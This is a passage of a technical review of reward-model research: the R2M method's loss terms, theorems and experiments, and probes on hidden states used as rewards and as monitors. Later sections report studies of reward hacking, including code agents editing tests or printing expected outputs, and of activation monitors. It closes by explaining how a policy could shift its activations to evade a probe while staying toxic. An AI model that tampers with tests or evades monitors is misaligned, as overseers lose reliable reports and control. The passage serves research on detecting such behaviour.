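In the first two groups the standardised scores are identical (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34), so the entropy is the same even though the variance differs by a factor of 100. Razin and colleagues found that this variance limits how quickly a policy can improve, but the entropy term can't reward increasing it by widening all the gaps between scores by the same factor. The term rewards groups in which one response stands out above the others. Going from scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2 would lower the entropy while reducing the variance by 85%.

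A small step that lowers the entropy also moves the scores in unexpected directions. If they start at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best and worst scores rise and the two middle ones fall. The Bradley-Terry term lowers the worst score, so the two parts of the loss partly conflict.

Huang and colleagues state that the entropy of a group of K responses reaches its maximum of log K as the scores converge, and approaches zero when one response dominates. A group of four with unequal scores can't reach either limit. Scores of 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 have an entropy of 1.01, while log 4 is 1.39. The lowest possible entropy is 0.79, which occurs when a single response stands out, however far ahead it is.

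If all the scores are exactly equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Programmers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator. All four values of p are then 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. This is the maximum entropy, where the slope is zero, so the term still does nothing to separate the responses, even though equal scores are the most complete case of the problem it was designed for.

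When scores are close but unequal, the push becomes stronger instead. A change of 0.1 in one score alters the standardised values ten times as much in the table's first group as in its second. Like GRPO's rescaling, this also amplifies noise. If quality contributes a variance of 0.0025 to the scores and random error contributes 0.01, 80% of the variation that the entropy term acts on is error.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives evidence that this kind of rescaling can do harm. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model, with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.6%, compared with 48.7% with it, and the responses were slightly more varied. On mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, the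 division made little difference. The experiment rescaled the policy's advantages, not a reward model's loss, so it is only indirect evidence about R2M, but noise enters both calculations in the same way.

The Bradley-Terry term is the part of the loss that can spread the scores, because it always favours a wider gap between the top and bottom of each group. So R2M has a way to counter near-equal scores, although it relies on its own rankings to do so.

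Changing the relative spacing of rewards within a group can still affect the policy. Under GRPO, the best of four responses has an advantage of 1.34 if their rewards are evenly spaced, and 1.73 if the other three have equal rewards. The entropy term can therefore concentrate training on the top response. This is one possible reason the policy did somewhat better with the term in the researchers' experiments.

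They also suggest that R2M gives higher average rewards than the frozen reward model because the entropy term makes it assign high scores to good responses with more confidence. But adding 5 to every score in a group changes neither the entropy nor the Bradley-Terry loss, so neither term directly favors a higher average. The higher average could come from better responses, from a side effect of changing the scoring head, or from both.

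### What the entropy theorem proves

According to Theorem 4.1 in the paper, the entropy term strictly reduces group degeneration, and giving the term more weight reduces it further. The proof defines the degree of degeneration as the entropy itself, so the theorem means that penalizing a quantity lowers it, and that a larger penalty lowers it more. This is true of penalties in general, under suitable conditions, and doesn't establish whether the scores spread out or become more accurate.

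The proof's conditions are also a problem. It compares the reward model that minimises the combined loss with the one that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss alone, and assumes the second is degenerate. But the Bradley-Terry loss for one winner and one loser has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. Unless something limits the size of the weights, the second reward model doesn't exist, and reducing the loss moves the two scores further apart.

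The proof also describes the Bradley-Terry loss as nearly flat when the scores are almost equal. As a function of the gap between the scores, the loss is much steeper there than at larger gaps, with a slope of −0.5 at a gap of 0 and about −0.05 at a gap of 3. The gradient for the model's weights could still be small if the two responses had almost identical vectors, but then the entropy term would also do little to separate the responses, because it acts through the same vectors.

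### Does policy feedback guarantee smaller errors?

Theorem 3.1 concerns the use of hidden states. It defines a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between its score and the true human preference reward, and gives two upper bounds:

error of the standard reward model ≤ C + S

error of R2M ≤ √(1 − γ) × C + S.

S grows as the policy's responses shift from those it gave at the start of training, and C is a constant that depends on how sharply scores can change with the hidden state. γ is the average cosine similarity between R2M's fused vector, which its cross-attention module produces, and an ideal vector that would represent the truly preferred response. If γ is 0.36, √(1 − γ) is 0.8. With C at 1 and S at 0.5, the bound is then 1.5 for the standard reward model and 1.3 for R2M.

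Huang and colleagues present the tighter bound as theoretical support for R2M. They do not raise the objections below, which anyone can check against the published proof.

A smaller upper bound on the error doesn't imply a smaller error. In the example, both bounds would hold if the standard reward model had an error of 0.4 and R2M had an error of 0.9. The proof also derives only R2M's bound, using the similarity between two vectors. It assumes a bound of C for the standard reward model because that model has no access to the hidden states. In effect, this treats a reward model that has learned from human preferences as if its γ were zero.

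The result also depends on γ being positive. A cosine similarity can be as low as −1, but the definition restricts γ to values between 0 and 1. If γ were −0.44, the factor √(1 − γ) would be 1.2 and R2M would have the looser bound. No experiment can measure γ, because nobody can observe the ideal vector. The paper says only that a trained cross-attention module achieves a positive value in practice. The module is trained with pseudo-labels, which can move the fused vector towards the ideal or away from it.

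One step of the proof is incorrect as written. It limits the distance between the fused vector and the ideal one by

distance² ≤ 2D² × (1 − cosine similarity),

where D is the greatest length either vector can have. This holds when the vectors are equally long, but the proof doesn't require that. Take the vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), with D at 1. They point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the formula gives a distance of zero. The actual distance is 0.5. For vectors of lengths a and b, the correct expression is

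distance² = (a − b)² + 2ab × (1 − cosine similarity),

and the proof omits the first term. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would repair this step, but the description of R2M includes no such scaling.

R2M was built to solve distribution shift, so the theorem's treatment of shift matters most. Both bounds contain the same S, so the theorem doesn't show that policy feedback reduces the error from shift. The proof also sets S to zero when there has been no shift, which amounts to assuming that the reward model, given the ideal vector, would make no errors on the starting policy's responses.

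The formulas show that the improvement from policy feedback makes up a smaller share of the total bound as the shift grows. A corollary states the opposite, and gives this as the reason the benefit becomes more pronounced. With C at 1 and γ at 0.36, policy feedback lowers the bound by 0.2 whatever the shift, which is 13% of the standard reward model's bound when S is 0.5 and 3% when S is 5.

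## What the R2M experiments show

The theorems don't prove that policy feedback makes a reward model more accurate, so the case for R2M depends on its experiments. In all the main comparisons, policies trained with R2M beat policies trained with a frozen reward model. It is less clear why they did better or whether R2M reduces over-optimisation.

### Results on dialogue and summaries

For dialogue, Huang and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Each run used eight responses of up to 512 tokens for each of 6,400 prompts, or 51,200 responses in total.

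For summarization, the R2M experiments started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. A reward model trained on the same dataset scored about a million summaries of up to 50 tokens, four per post.

AlpacaEval 2 supplied the win rates for dialogue. For summaries, GPT-4 compared the policy's summary with the one in the dataset.

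| Policy and measure | Starting model | RLOO | RLOO with R2M | GRPO | GRPO with R2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, win rate | 22.6% | 30.2% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B, length-controlled | 22.9% | 28.4% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, win rate | 15.8% | 26.0% | 31.2% | 25.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, length-controlled | 15.5% | 21.9% | 24.8% | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 42.3% | 75.3% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 81.0% |

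R2M helped by similar amounts with RLOO and GRPO, which makes it less likely that it worked simply by acting like a higher learning rate. R2M's Bradley-Terry loss widens the gaps between scores, and with RLOO wider gaps mean larger advantages. GRPO removes that effect by rescaling each group's scores.

The gain was larger for LLaMA3 than for Qwen, but the results don't show which differences between the set-ups explain this. LLaMA3 is the larger policy, it belongs to the same model family as the reward model, and its final weight on policy feedback was 0.4, compared with 0.3 for Qwen.

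The length-controlled gains, between 2.9 and 6.1 points, are the safer estimate of R2M's benefit, because answer length may explain part of its higher win rates. With RLOO, adding R2M made the average response about 8% shorter for both policies. But the correction for length lowered R2M's win rate more than plain RLOO's, by 3.7 points against 1.8 for LLaMA3 and by 6.4 against 4.1 for Qwen. With GRPO, the correction also lowered the win rate more when R2M was added. The correction uses the difference in length on each prompt, so R2M may have won mostly on prompts where its answers were relatively long, even though they were shorter on average.

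The researchers also used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 rates answers in short conversations out of 10. Adding R2M to a training algorithm raised these ratings by 0.2 or 0.3. The increase is small but useful, because a model can improve on AlpacaEval without improving on MT-Bench. For example, plain GRPO raised Qwen's AlpacaEval win rate by almost ten points, while its MT-Bench rating fell from 6.4 to 6.3.

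### How much could be chance?

AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, and a different set of prompts would have given somewhat different win rates. For a win rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for LLaMA3 with RLOO and 1.7 with R2M. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gain would run from 3.4 to 12.6. For Qwen's 5.2-point gain, the interval would run from 0.8 to 9.6. The true intervals are probably narrower, because both policies answered the same prompts and the judge gives partial credit when uncertain. Qwen's length-controlled gain of 2.9 points is harder to distinguish from chance. The paper doesn't give the number of posts in the summary test, so that test's sampling error is unknown.

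These intervals leave out the variation between training runs. Runs with different random seeds can produce policies of different quality, but Huang and colleagues report a single result for each configuration. Wolf and colleagues, by comparison, used eight seeds for nearly every configuration in their simulation of repeated RLHF.

The consistency of the results partly makes up for this. R2M won all six raw win-rate comparisons, four on dialogue and two on summaries. If R2M made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of six wins would be 1 in 64. But the comparisons share prompts, judges and reward models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

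### Which parts of R2M help?

R2M adds policy feedback, gives the reward model more weights to train, and keeps training it with a new loss. The researchers removed or replaced some of these parts and also tried two simpler ways to improve the reward model. All the versions below use RLOO.

| Version | LLaMA3 win rate | LLaMA3 length-controlled | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 30.2% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
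| Reward model given extra training on labelled pairs beforehand | 32.2% | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the scoring head retrained during the run | 31.8% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% | 25.4% | not reported |
| R2M with no reward-model training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M without the Bradley-Terry term | 35.7% | 31.5% | not reported |
| R2M without the entropy term | 36.2% | 32.3% | not reported |
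| Full R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Policy feedback is harmful until the reward model learns to use it. When the cross-attention module was left untrained, LLaMA3's win rate was about the same as with random noise, and both were lower than with plain RLOO. On summaries, performance fell by almost 25 points with the untrained module.

Retraining alone isn't enough either. Updating only the scoring head gave a small gain in dialogue but lowered the summary win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. On their conference poster, Huang and colleagues describe head updates and extra training beforehand as providing "only limited improvements", but both made the policy worse on summaries.

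The reward model's mistakes may have harmed the summary runs more than the dialogue runs. With four responses per post, a million summaries give 250,000 pseudo-labelled pairs, compared with 6,400 in a dialogue run. Each label is also less reliable. If the reward model's errors are random, as in the earlier example, the label is right 96% of the time for groups of eight but only about 89% for groups of four. The decline in the baseline whose reward model had extra training beforehand may have a different cause. According to the paper, the labelled pairs for that baseline came from UltraFeedback, and general dialogue would be poor training data for a reward model specialised in summaries.

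Full R2M scored 14.7 points higher on summaries than retraining the head alone. This is the strongest evidence that the cross-attention module and its inputs provide a benefit that retraining the head can't.

The evidence for the two parts of the loss is weaker. R2M kept 5.5 points of its 8-point gain without the Bradley-Terry term and 6 points without the entropy term. These drops of 2.5 and 2 points are about the size of the standard error, so they don't support the R2M paper's claim that every component is indispensable. The entropy term also worked surprisingly well alone, given that it doesn't specify which response should win. Part of R2M's benefit may therefore come from concentrating policy training on the top response rather than from judging quality better.

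### Does the policy's current state matter?

The noise test shows that the policy's hidden states contain information useful for scoring. But any reasonable representation of the text should beat noise, so the test doesn't show that the information has to come from the policy, or from its current version.

Two further controls, which Huang and colleagues do not report, could settle this. One would feed the cross-attention module the reward model's own hidden states for every token. R2M's original vector comes only from the last token, so the module might help just by giving the scoring head direct access to the rest of the response. The other control would use hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy. It would still have a second language model process the text, with the same number of trainable weights, but would have no information about how the policy had changed. If it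 performed as well as R2M, the benefit would come from having a second model process the text, and keeping up with the policy would be unnecessary.

Their accuracy test gives some support to the second-reader explanation. It used 1,024 preference pairs from UltraFeedback's test set.

| Policy supplying the hidden states | Accuracy of the original reward model | Accuracy of R2M at the start of the run | Accuracy of R2M at the end |
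|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.3% | 68.3% | 77.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 72.3% | 69.2% | 78.6% |

With 1,024 pairs, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain gains of 5.1 and 6.3 points. But UltraFeedback's responses come from other models and stay the same throughout training, so the gains don't show that R2M became better at ranking the policy's latest responses. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on UltraFeedback and accuracy on a policy's own responses can move in opposite directions.

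The size of the gain is also surprising for a method that uses no new labels. Averaging two scorers can raise accuracy if they make different mistakes, but R2M's feedback scorer learned from 6,400 pairs labeled largely by the original reward model, so we would expect it to share many of that model's errors. If two scorers were each as accurate as the original model and their errors were normally distributed and unrelated, a 60/40 weighted average would be right about 79% of the time, which is close to R2M's result with LLaMA3.

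In the dialogue experiments, the reward model's learning rate was only one millionth. With the Adam optimiser, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each update, so 100 updates would change it by about 0.0001. Many small coordinated changes can still have a large effect, and the retrained scoring head may account for some of the improvement. Accuracy figures for the version that retrained only the head would help separate these explanations, but the published accuracy comparison covers only the original reward model and R2M.

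GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels used to measure accuracy, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval. If R2M moved the reward model closer to GPT-4's preferences, accuracy and win rates would both rise even if people did not prefer the new answers.

### Memory and time

Huang and colleagues measured R2M's overhead by comparing the peak memory on a single GPU and the total running time of RLOO with and without R2M, using the LLaMA3 set-up. They describe the increase in memory and time as negligible. They also found that one R2M update needed substantially less memory and time than one update of the entire reward model. For this comparison, they turned off gradient computation in the policy to isolate the memory and time used by the reward model update and to avoid running out of memory.

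Most of the saving comes from training fewer weights. Training with Adam often takes about 16 bytes of memory per trainable parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model that is 128 gigabytes, usually divided among several GPUs. R2M's cross-attention module would need about half a gigabyte. Because the reward model's language model stays frozen, R2M also avoids passing gradients through it, and the update can reuse the vector the language model computes for each response.

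The comparison with a full update measures computing resources but not the quality of the resulting policy. A fully updated reward model might produce a better policy, or it might learn more of its own errors from the pseudo-labels. The dialogue and summary tests don't include ensembles, uncertainty penalties or retraining on newly labelled responses, so they don't show whether R2M handles an outdated reward model better than the main alternatives. R2M could still be worth using if it produced a slightly weaker policy than retraining with new human labels, because it avoids the cost and delay of collecting them.

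### Has R2M reduced over-optimisation?

The paper presents its training curves as evidence that R2M resists over-optimisation. Every five steps, the researchers sampled 128 test prompts, had the policy answer them, and averaged the rewards. The average was higher with R2M than with plain RLOO, but the R2M reward model scored the R2M responses and the frozen reward model scored the RLOO responses. The two models' scores have no common zero point, so a higher average doesn't show that the responses were better. Scoring both sets with the same independent reward model would have made them comparable.

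Even on a common scale, a rising training reward couldn't rule out over-optimisation. A gold-reward curve would be a better test, but the experiments don't include one.

R2M also moved the policy further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Because the resulting policies also had higher win rates, Huang and colleagues argue that R2M allows more aggressive updates in the right direction. They may be right, but a policy can improve by moving further even when its reward model is no better. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' formula, with a at 1 and b at 0.4, gold reward rises from 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4 to 1.68 at 9, and peaks at a divergence of about 20. If RLOO had stopped at 4 and R2M at 9, R2M would have the better policy although both followed the same curve.

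The published win rates give only one point for each run, so they don't show whether R2M improves the curve of quality against KL divergence or only moves policies along the same curve faster. To tell these apart, we would need win rates at several checkpoints, plotted against KL divergence. If R2M's policies did better at equal KL, the reward model would be giving better guidance. If their quality also peaked later or declined less, R2M would be reducing over-optimisation.

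The runs may also have been too short to be a demanding test. The dialogue runs lasted only 100 steps, and plain RLOO still finished well above the starting model in AlpacaEval. In the Cooper experiments on mathematics, the fixed reward model's failure became visible around step 120. The tasks and models were different, so that isn't a general threshold, but it shows that a run can seem to be going well for 100 steps and then collapse. Huang and colleagues compare hidden states from checkpoints as late as step 240 but don't give win rates for those checkpoints, although their appendix refers to R2M's "long-horizon stability".

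The reported results include no human ratings of the finished policies, which would test whether the higher win rates reflect something people value. None of the policies has more than 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from optimisation against the same reward model, so R2M's gains may not carry over to larger ones.

A more direct test would be to repeat the paper's example of reward hacking, the run that collapsed into apologies, with R2M and see whether policy feedback lets the reward model stop rewarding apologies. The researchers could also have sorted responses from RLOO and R2M by hand, as they did for their comparison of hidden states, and counted how often each policy exploited the reward model. The paper reports neither test, so its evidence that R2M improves policies over short runs is considerably stronger than its evidence that R2M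 prevents reward hacking.

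## Rewards and warnings read from a model's activations

R2M adds the policy's hidden states to a text-based reward model. Other designs compute the whole score from hidden states, also called activations. The model that writes a response already produces these vectors, so a probe with a few thousand or a few hundred thousand weights can replace a reward model with billions. Some of these probes pick or reward finished responses, while others give warnings while the model is still writing.

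### SWIFT: a linear score from every layer

In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether hidden states reveal that a solution is wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and averaged its hidden states over each solution. A linear classifier trained on these averages from any single layer distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones about 80% of the time.

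Their reward model, SWIFT, consists of two linear functions. For each token t of a response, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. The first function turns that vector into a reward, rₜ. The second turns it into a gate, gₜ, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. The score for the whole response is

R = (the sum of gₜ × rₜ over all tokens) / (the sum of gₜ over all tokens).

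If a response had three tokens with rewards of 2, −4 and 1 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, its score would be 1.9/1.5, or 1.27. The second token has a very low reward but counts for little because its gate is only 0.1. Dividing by the sum of the gates makes the score an average, so a response doesn't score higher just because it has more tokens. In practice, SWIFT gave some of its most extreme values to numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer".

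Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers plus an embedding layer, each with 4,096 numbers per token, so SWIFT needs about 270,000 weights for it. That is less than 0.005% of the size of the text-based reward models in the comparison. The training labels record only whether each solution reached the reference answer, so SWIFT learns to predict correctness but not which of two correct answers people would prefer.

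Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT separately for each task and each policy, on eight responses to each of 6,000 questions. They then used it to choose among N responses to each of 500 test questions per task. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen responses, averaged over three policies and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

| Task | Skywork-8B | Eurus-7B | Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the task | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
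| MATH | 52.9% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4% | 84.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2% | 46.5% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.2% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned Eurus-7B, because it also learned from the policies' own solutions to these tasks. On code comprehension, SWIFT beats the original Eurus-7B by 20.9 points and the fine-tuned version by 8. The 8-point lead is better evidence that using hidden states helps. On GSM8K, SWIFT's lead over the fine-tuned model is too small to mean much.

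SWIFT also remained more reliable as N grew. Ministral-8B answered AQuA-RAT questions correctly 56.6% of the time with a single response. Choosing the best of 64 responses with the original Eurus-7B reduced accuracy to 27.2%, a severe case of over-optimisation, while choosing with SWIFT raised it to 78.0%. The fine-tuned Eurus-7B reached 71.0%, so training on the policy's own responses accounted for much of the improvement. None of these experiments trained a policy against SWIFT, which would have been a harder test.

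SWIFT was almost as accurate when it used only four of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, averaging 74.5% on the three mathematics tasks, compared with 74.6% for the full version. A version that used only the model's output scores for possible next tokens, which some closed models make available, reached 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork-8B. Averaging SWIFT's score with a text-based reward model's score improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but made little difference on MATH. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of scorer catch different errors.

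### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

A probe's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long answers. Checking a claim properly requires a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every response in training. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited number of claims and trained probes to imitate its verdicts. The pipeline works as follows:

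1. A localisation probe scores each token as the model writes, to find where individual factual claims begin and end.
2. A classification probe reads the hidden states across each claim and estimates the probability that it is false.
3. When that probability is high, the policy gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
4. A retraction probe or a correction probe reads the hidden states across the policy's reply and estimates whether it properly resolves the error.
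5. The base model judges whether the reply is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of these two judgements and the probe's score.

Corrections are harder to learn than retractions because the policy has to supply the right fact. To keep it from learning to retract everything, the training objective pushed it towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place, and another 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting each reply into the answer before the policy continued, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and its own replies inserted, the original model already reduced hallucinations by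 about 31%, so roughly half of the 58% reduction required no reinforcement learning.

On held-out examples, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen false claim scored higher than a randomly chosen true one 94% of the time (guessing gives 50%). In live use, 85% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 56 of every 100 false claims. Of those 56, the system corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24.

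The probes' main advantage was their low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost them $3,818 and would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search. The probes also beat asking Gemma to rate its own replies from 1 to 10. When each method chose the best of 256 replies, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's hidden states evidently contained information about its errors that its written ratings didn't reflect.

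Several checks suggest that the policy didn't earn its reward through a trick. Its answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't become vaguer. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so an error in its judgement would affect both. The researchers audited its verdicts by hand to limit this risk.

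The most important safeguard was that the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. Changes to the policy's weights could not alter the hidden states for a given text, so the policy could raise its score only by writing different text. In this respect the reward works like a text-based reward model with a very small scoring head. It therefore lacks the information about the policy's current state that R2M tries to add.

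### Predicting a reward instead of judging a response

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which uses a probe on hidden states to predict how often the policy will succeed on a prompt. A program checks each answer and supplies the reward, and the probe's prediction is the baseline subtracted from it. If the probe predicts a 30% success rate, a correct response has an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one has −0.3.

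The probe is a linear regression. Its inputs are hidden states from one layer, averaged over the last tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and measures of the policy's uncertainty about its next token. The policy writes two responses per prompt, and each response's baseline comes from the other's hidden states, which keeps the gradient unbiased, as in RLOO. In a test on mathematics, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 40.7% without this swap.

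With Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for RLOO using two responses per prompt and 56.8 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using eight. Choi and colleagues retrained the probe at every step, and it stayed accurate as the policy changed. But an accurate baseline only reduces noise in training and can't correct a reward that favours bad responses.

### What the labels teach a probe

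Probes can pick up misleading cues, just as text-based reward models do. For example, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a linear head on the hidden states of a frozen vision-language model to score human-written captions above model-written captions for the same images. On a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, the head chose the better response 36% of the time. In every best-of-N test, it selected captions with more hallucinations.

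They argue that the head had learned to tell human captions from model captions, which differ in length and style as well as accuracy. To avoid this, they made the bad examples by taking human captions and usually changing a single detail, such as a colour or a number. Because both versions had the same author and almost the same wording, the head had to rely on the changed fact. A head with a few thousand weights, reading the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of image-related preferences. GPT-4o scored 65.8%.

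Even good labels can emphasise different errors. Two heads trained on different kinds of edits scored similarly on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed more at judging hallucinations (72.0% and 78.4%). Another head was trained on the policy's own captions, which an automatic check had sorted by whether they mentioned objects missing from the image. Best-of-N selection with this head cut the share of captions mentioning such objects by 5.1 points, although it scored lower on VL-RewardBench than the heads trained on edits. As with the reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, accuracy on a fixed dataset was a poor predictor of usefulness with a particular policy.

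The last layer was never the best one, and in one model an intermediate layer beat it by 5.8 points. R2M uses only the last layer, which may not be the best choice, although these results come from vision-language models.

### Warnings while the model is writing

A probe can also score a response before it is finished. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this on Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. Sparse autoencoders converted the hidden states of the last four layers into long lists of features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier for each layer then estimated the probability of reward hacking at each token. The monitor averaged these estimates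 over tokens and layers, and raised an alarm if the average was at least 0.5.

The classifiers' training labels recorded which version of the model had produced the hidden states, with no separate labels for individual responses. The classifiers could therefore have learned to recognise the fine-tuned model instead of the behaviour, much as the caption head recognised authors. The researchers checked the monitor by comparing its alarms with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, and by testing it on models not seen in training, whose fine-tuning data mixed the two kinds of example.

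| Share of reward-hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon, F1 | Llama, F1 | Qwen, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The perfect scores in the first row mean that GPT-4o disagreed with none of the monitor's alarms on the ordinary models. The other rows are harder to interpret because F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks the monitor catches, and doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89 without distinguishing between answers.

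The signal's timing depended on the model family. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the estimated probability peaked early for Llama but rose towards the end for Qwen. Falcon's estimate rose late if its fine-tuning data contained few reward-hacking examples, and was more even otherwise. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest using the early signals to intervene before the user sees an answer. But a classifier that recognised the fine-tuned model could also respond early, before the model had done anything wrong.

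### Detecting shortcuts in code

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a later monitor on labels for individual attempts. They had Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in up to three rounds of writing code and running tests. The model could edit the tests in some problems. Where the tests were read-only, it could still cheat by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained such a shortcut. The dataset has 173,561 attempts, about 20% of which contain shortcuts. In an audit of 305 test attempts, a person working with a language model agreed with 97% of the labels.

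The researchers labelled a shortcut as cheating even when it failed. For example, an agent might delete one failing test but gain nothing because another test still fails. If only successful cheating counted, this attempt would be labelled honest. Where the model could edit the tests, only 294 of the 11,003 training attempts that contained shortcuts were successful by this definition, so nearly all the tampering would have been labelled honest. Monitors trained on those labels ranked attempted shortcuts with an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65, often worse than guessing. The same monitors reached 0.96 to 0.998 when trained on labels that counted failed attempts as cheating.

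The main monitor for use during generation, MultiMax, reads layers 18 and 24 of the model's 36. A linear function scores each token, and the attempt's score is the average of the eight highest token scores. This suits shortcuts that take only a few tokens, which an average over the whole response could hide. The AUCs below compare attempts at the same problem, so a monitor can't get a high AUC just by detecting problems that invite cheating.

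| Monitor | What it uses | AUC | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | The finished attempt, read as text | 0.785 | 35.7 ms |
| Simple file features | 22 properties of the final code and tests | 0.985 | 1.2 ms |
| MultiMax | Hidden states from writing the code | 0.987 | 3.2 ms |
| Self-report probe | Hidden states after a question about honesty | 0.993 | 30.8 ms |
| Combined monitor | Hidden states and file features | 0.997 | 8.4 ms |

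At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest attempts, the combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts, compared with 91% to 93% for self-report probes. The simple file features did almost as well as MultiMax overall, and better when the model could edit the tests. One reason to use hidden states anyway is that MultiMax did better on read-only problems, with an AUC of 0.997 compared with 0.973 for the file features. Another is that hidden states can be read while the model is still working, before the final files exist.

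To see how early the signal appeared, the researchers replayed finished attempts and stopped at different points in the last round.

| Share of the last round written | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The warning is weak at first when tests are read-only and becomes dependable only in the last quarter. When tests are editable, it is fairly strong from the start, possibly because the hidden states also reflect earlier rounds. Jiang and colleagues didn't mark where each shortcut began, so the table doesn't show whether the monitor can give a warning before the model starts to cheat.

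The original prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", which could have made cheating unusually easy to recognise. The researchers therefore applied the monitors, with the same thresholds, to attempts written under neutral prompts. With read-only tests, only 0.9% of these attempts contained shortcuts. MultiMax caught 73% of them and falsely flagged 0.1% of honest attempts. With editable tests, the model still cheated in 19.5% of attempts, and MultiMax caught 82% of these and falsely flagged 3% of honest attempts. In both cases, roughly 87% of its alarms would have been correct. The read-only figures are imprecise because they are based on only 37 shortcuts.

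### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

If a probe's score becomes part of the training objective, the policy may learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing its behaviour. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and a probe uses the first as its toxicity score. A toxic response produces the hidden state (2, 3). Training against the probe could shift it to (−1, 3), which the probe would score as harmless. If the later layers use only the second number, the model will still write the same toxic response. Retraining the probe might restore detection, since the new probe could use the second number.

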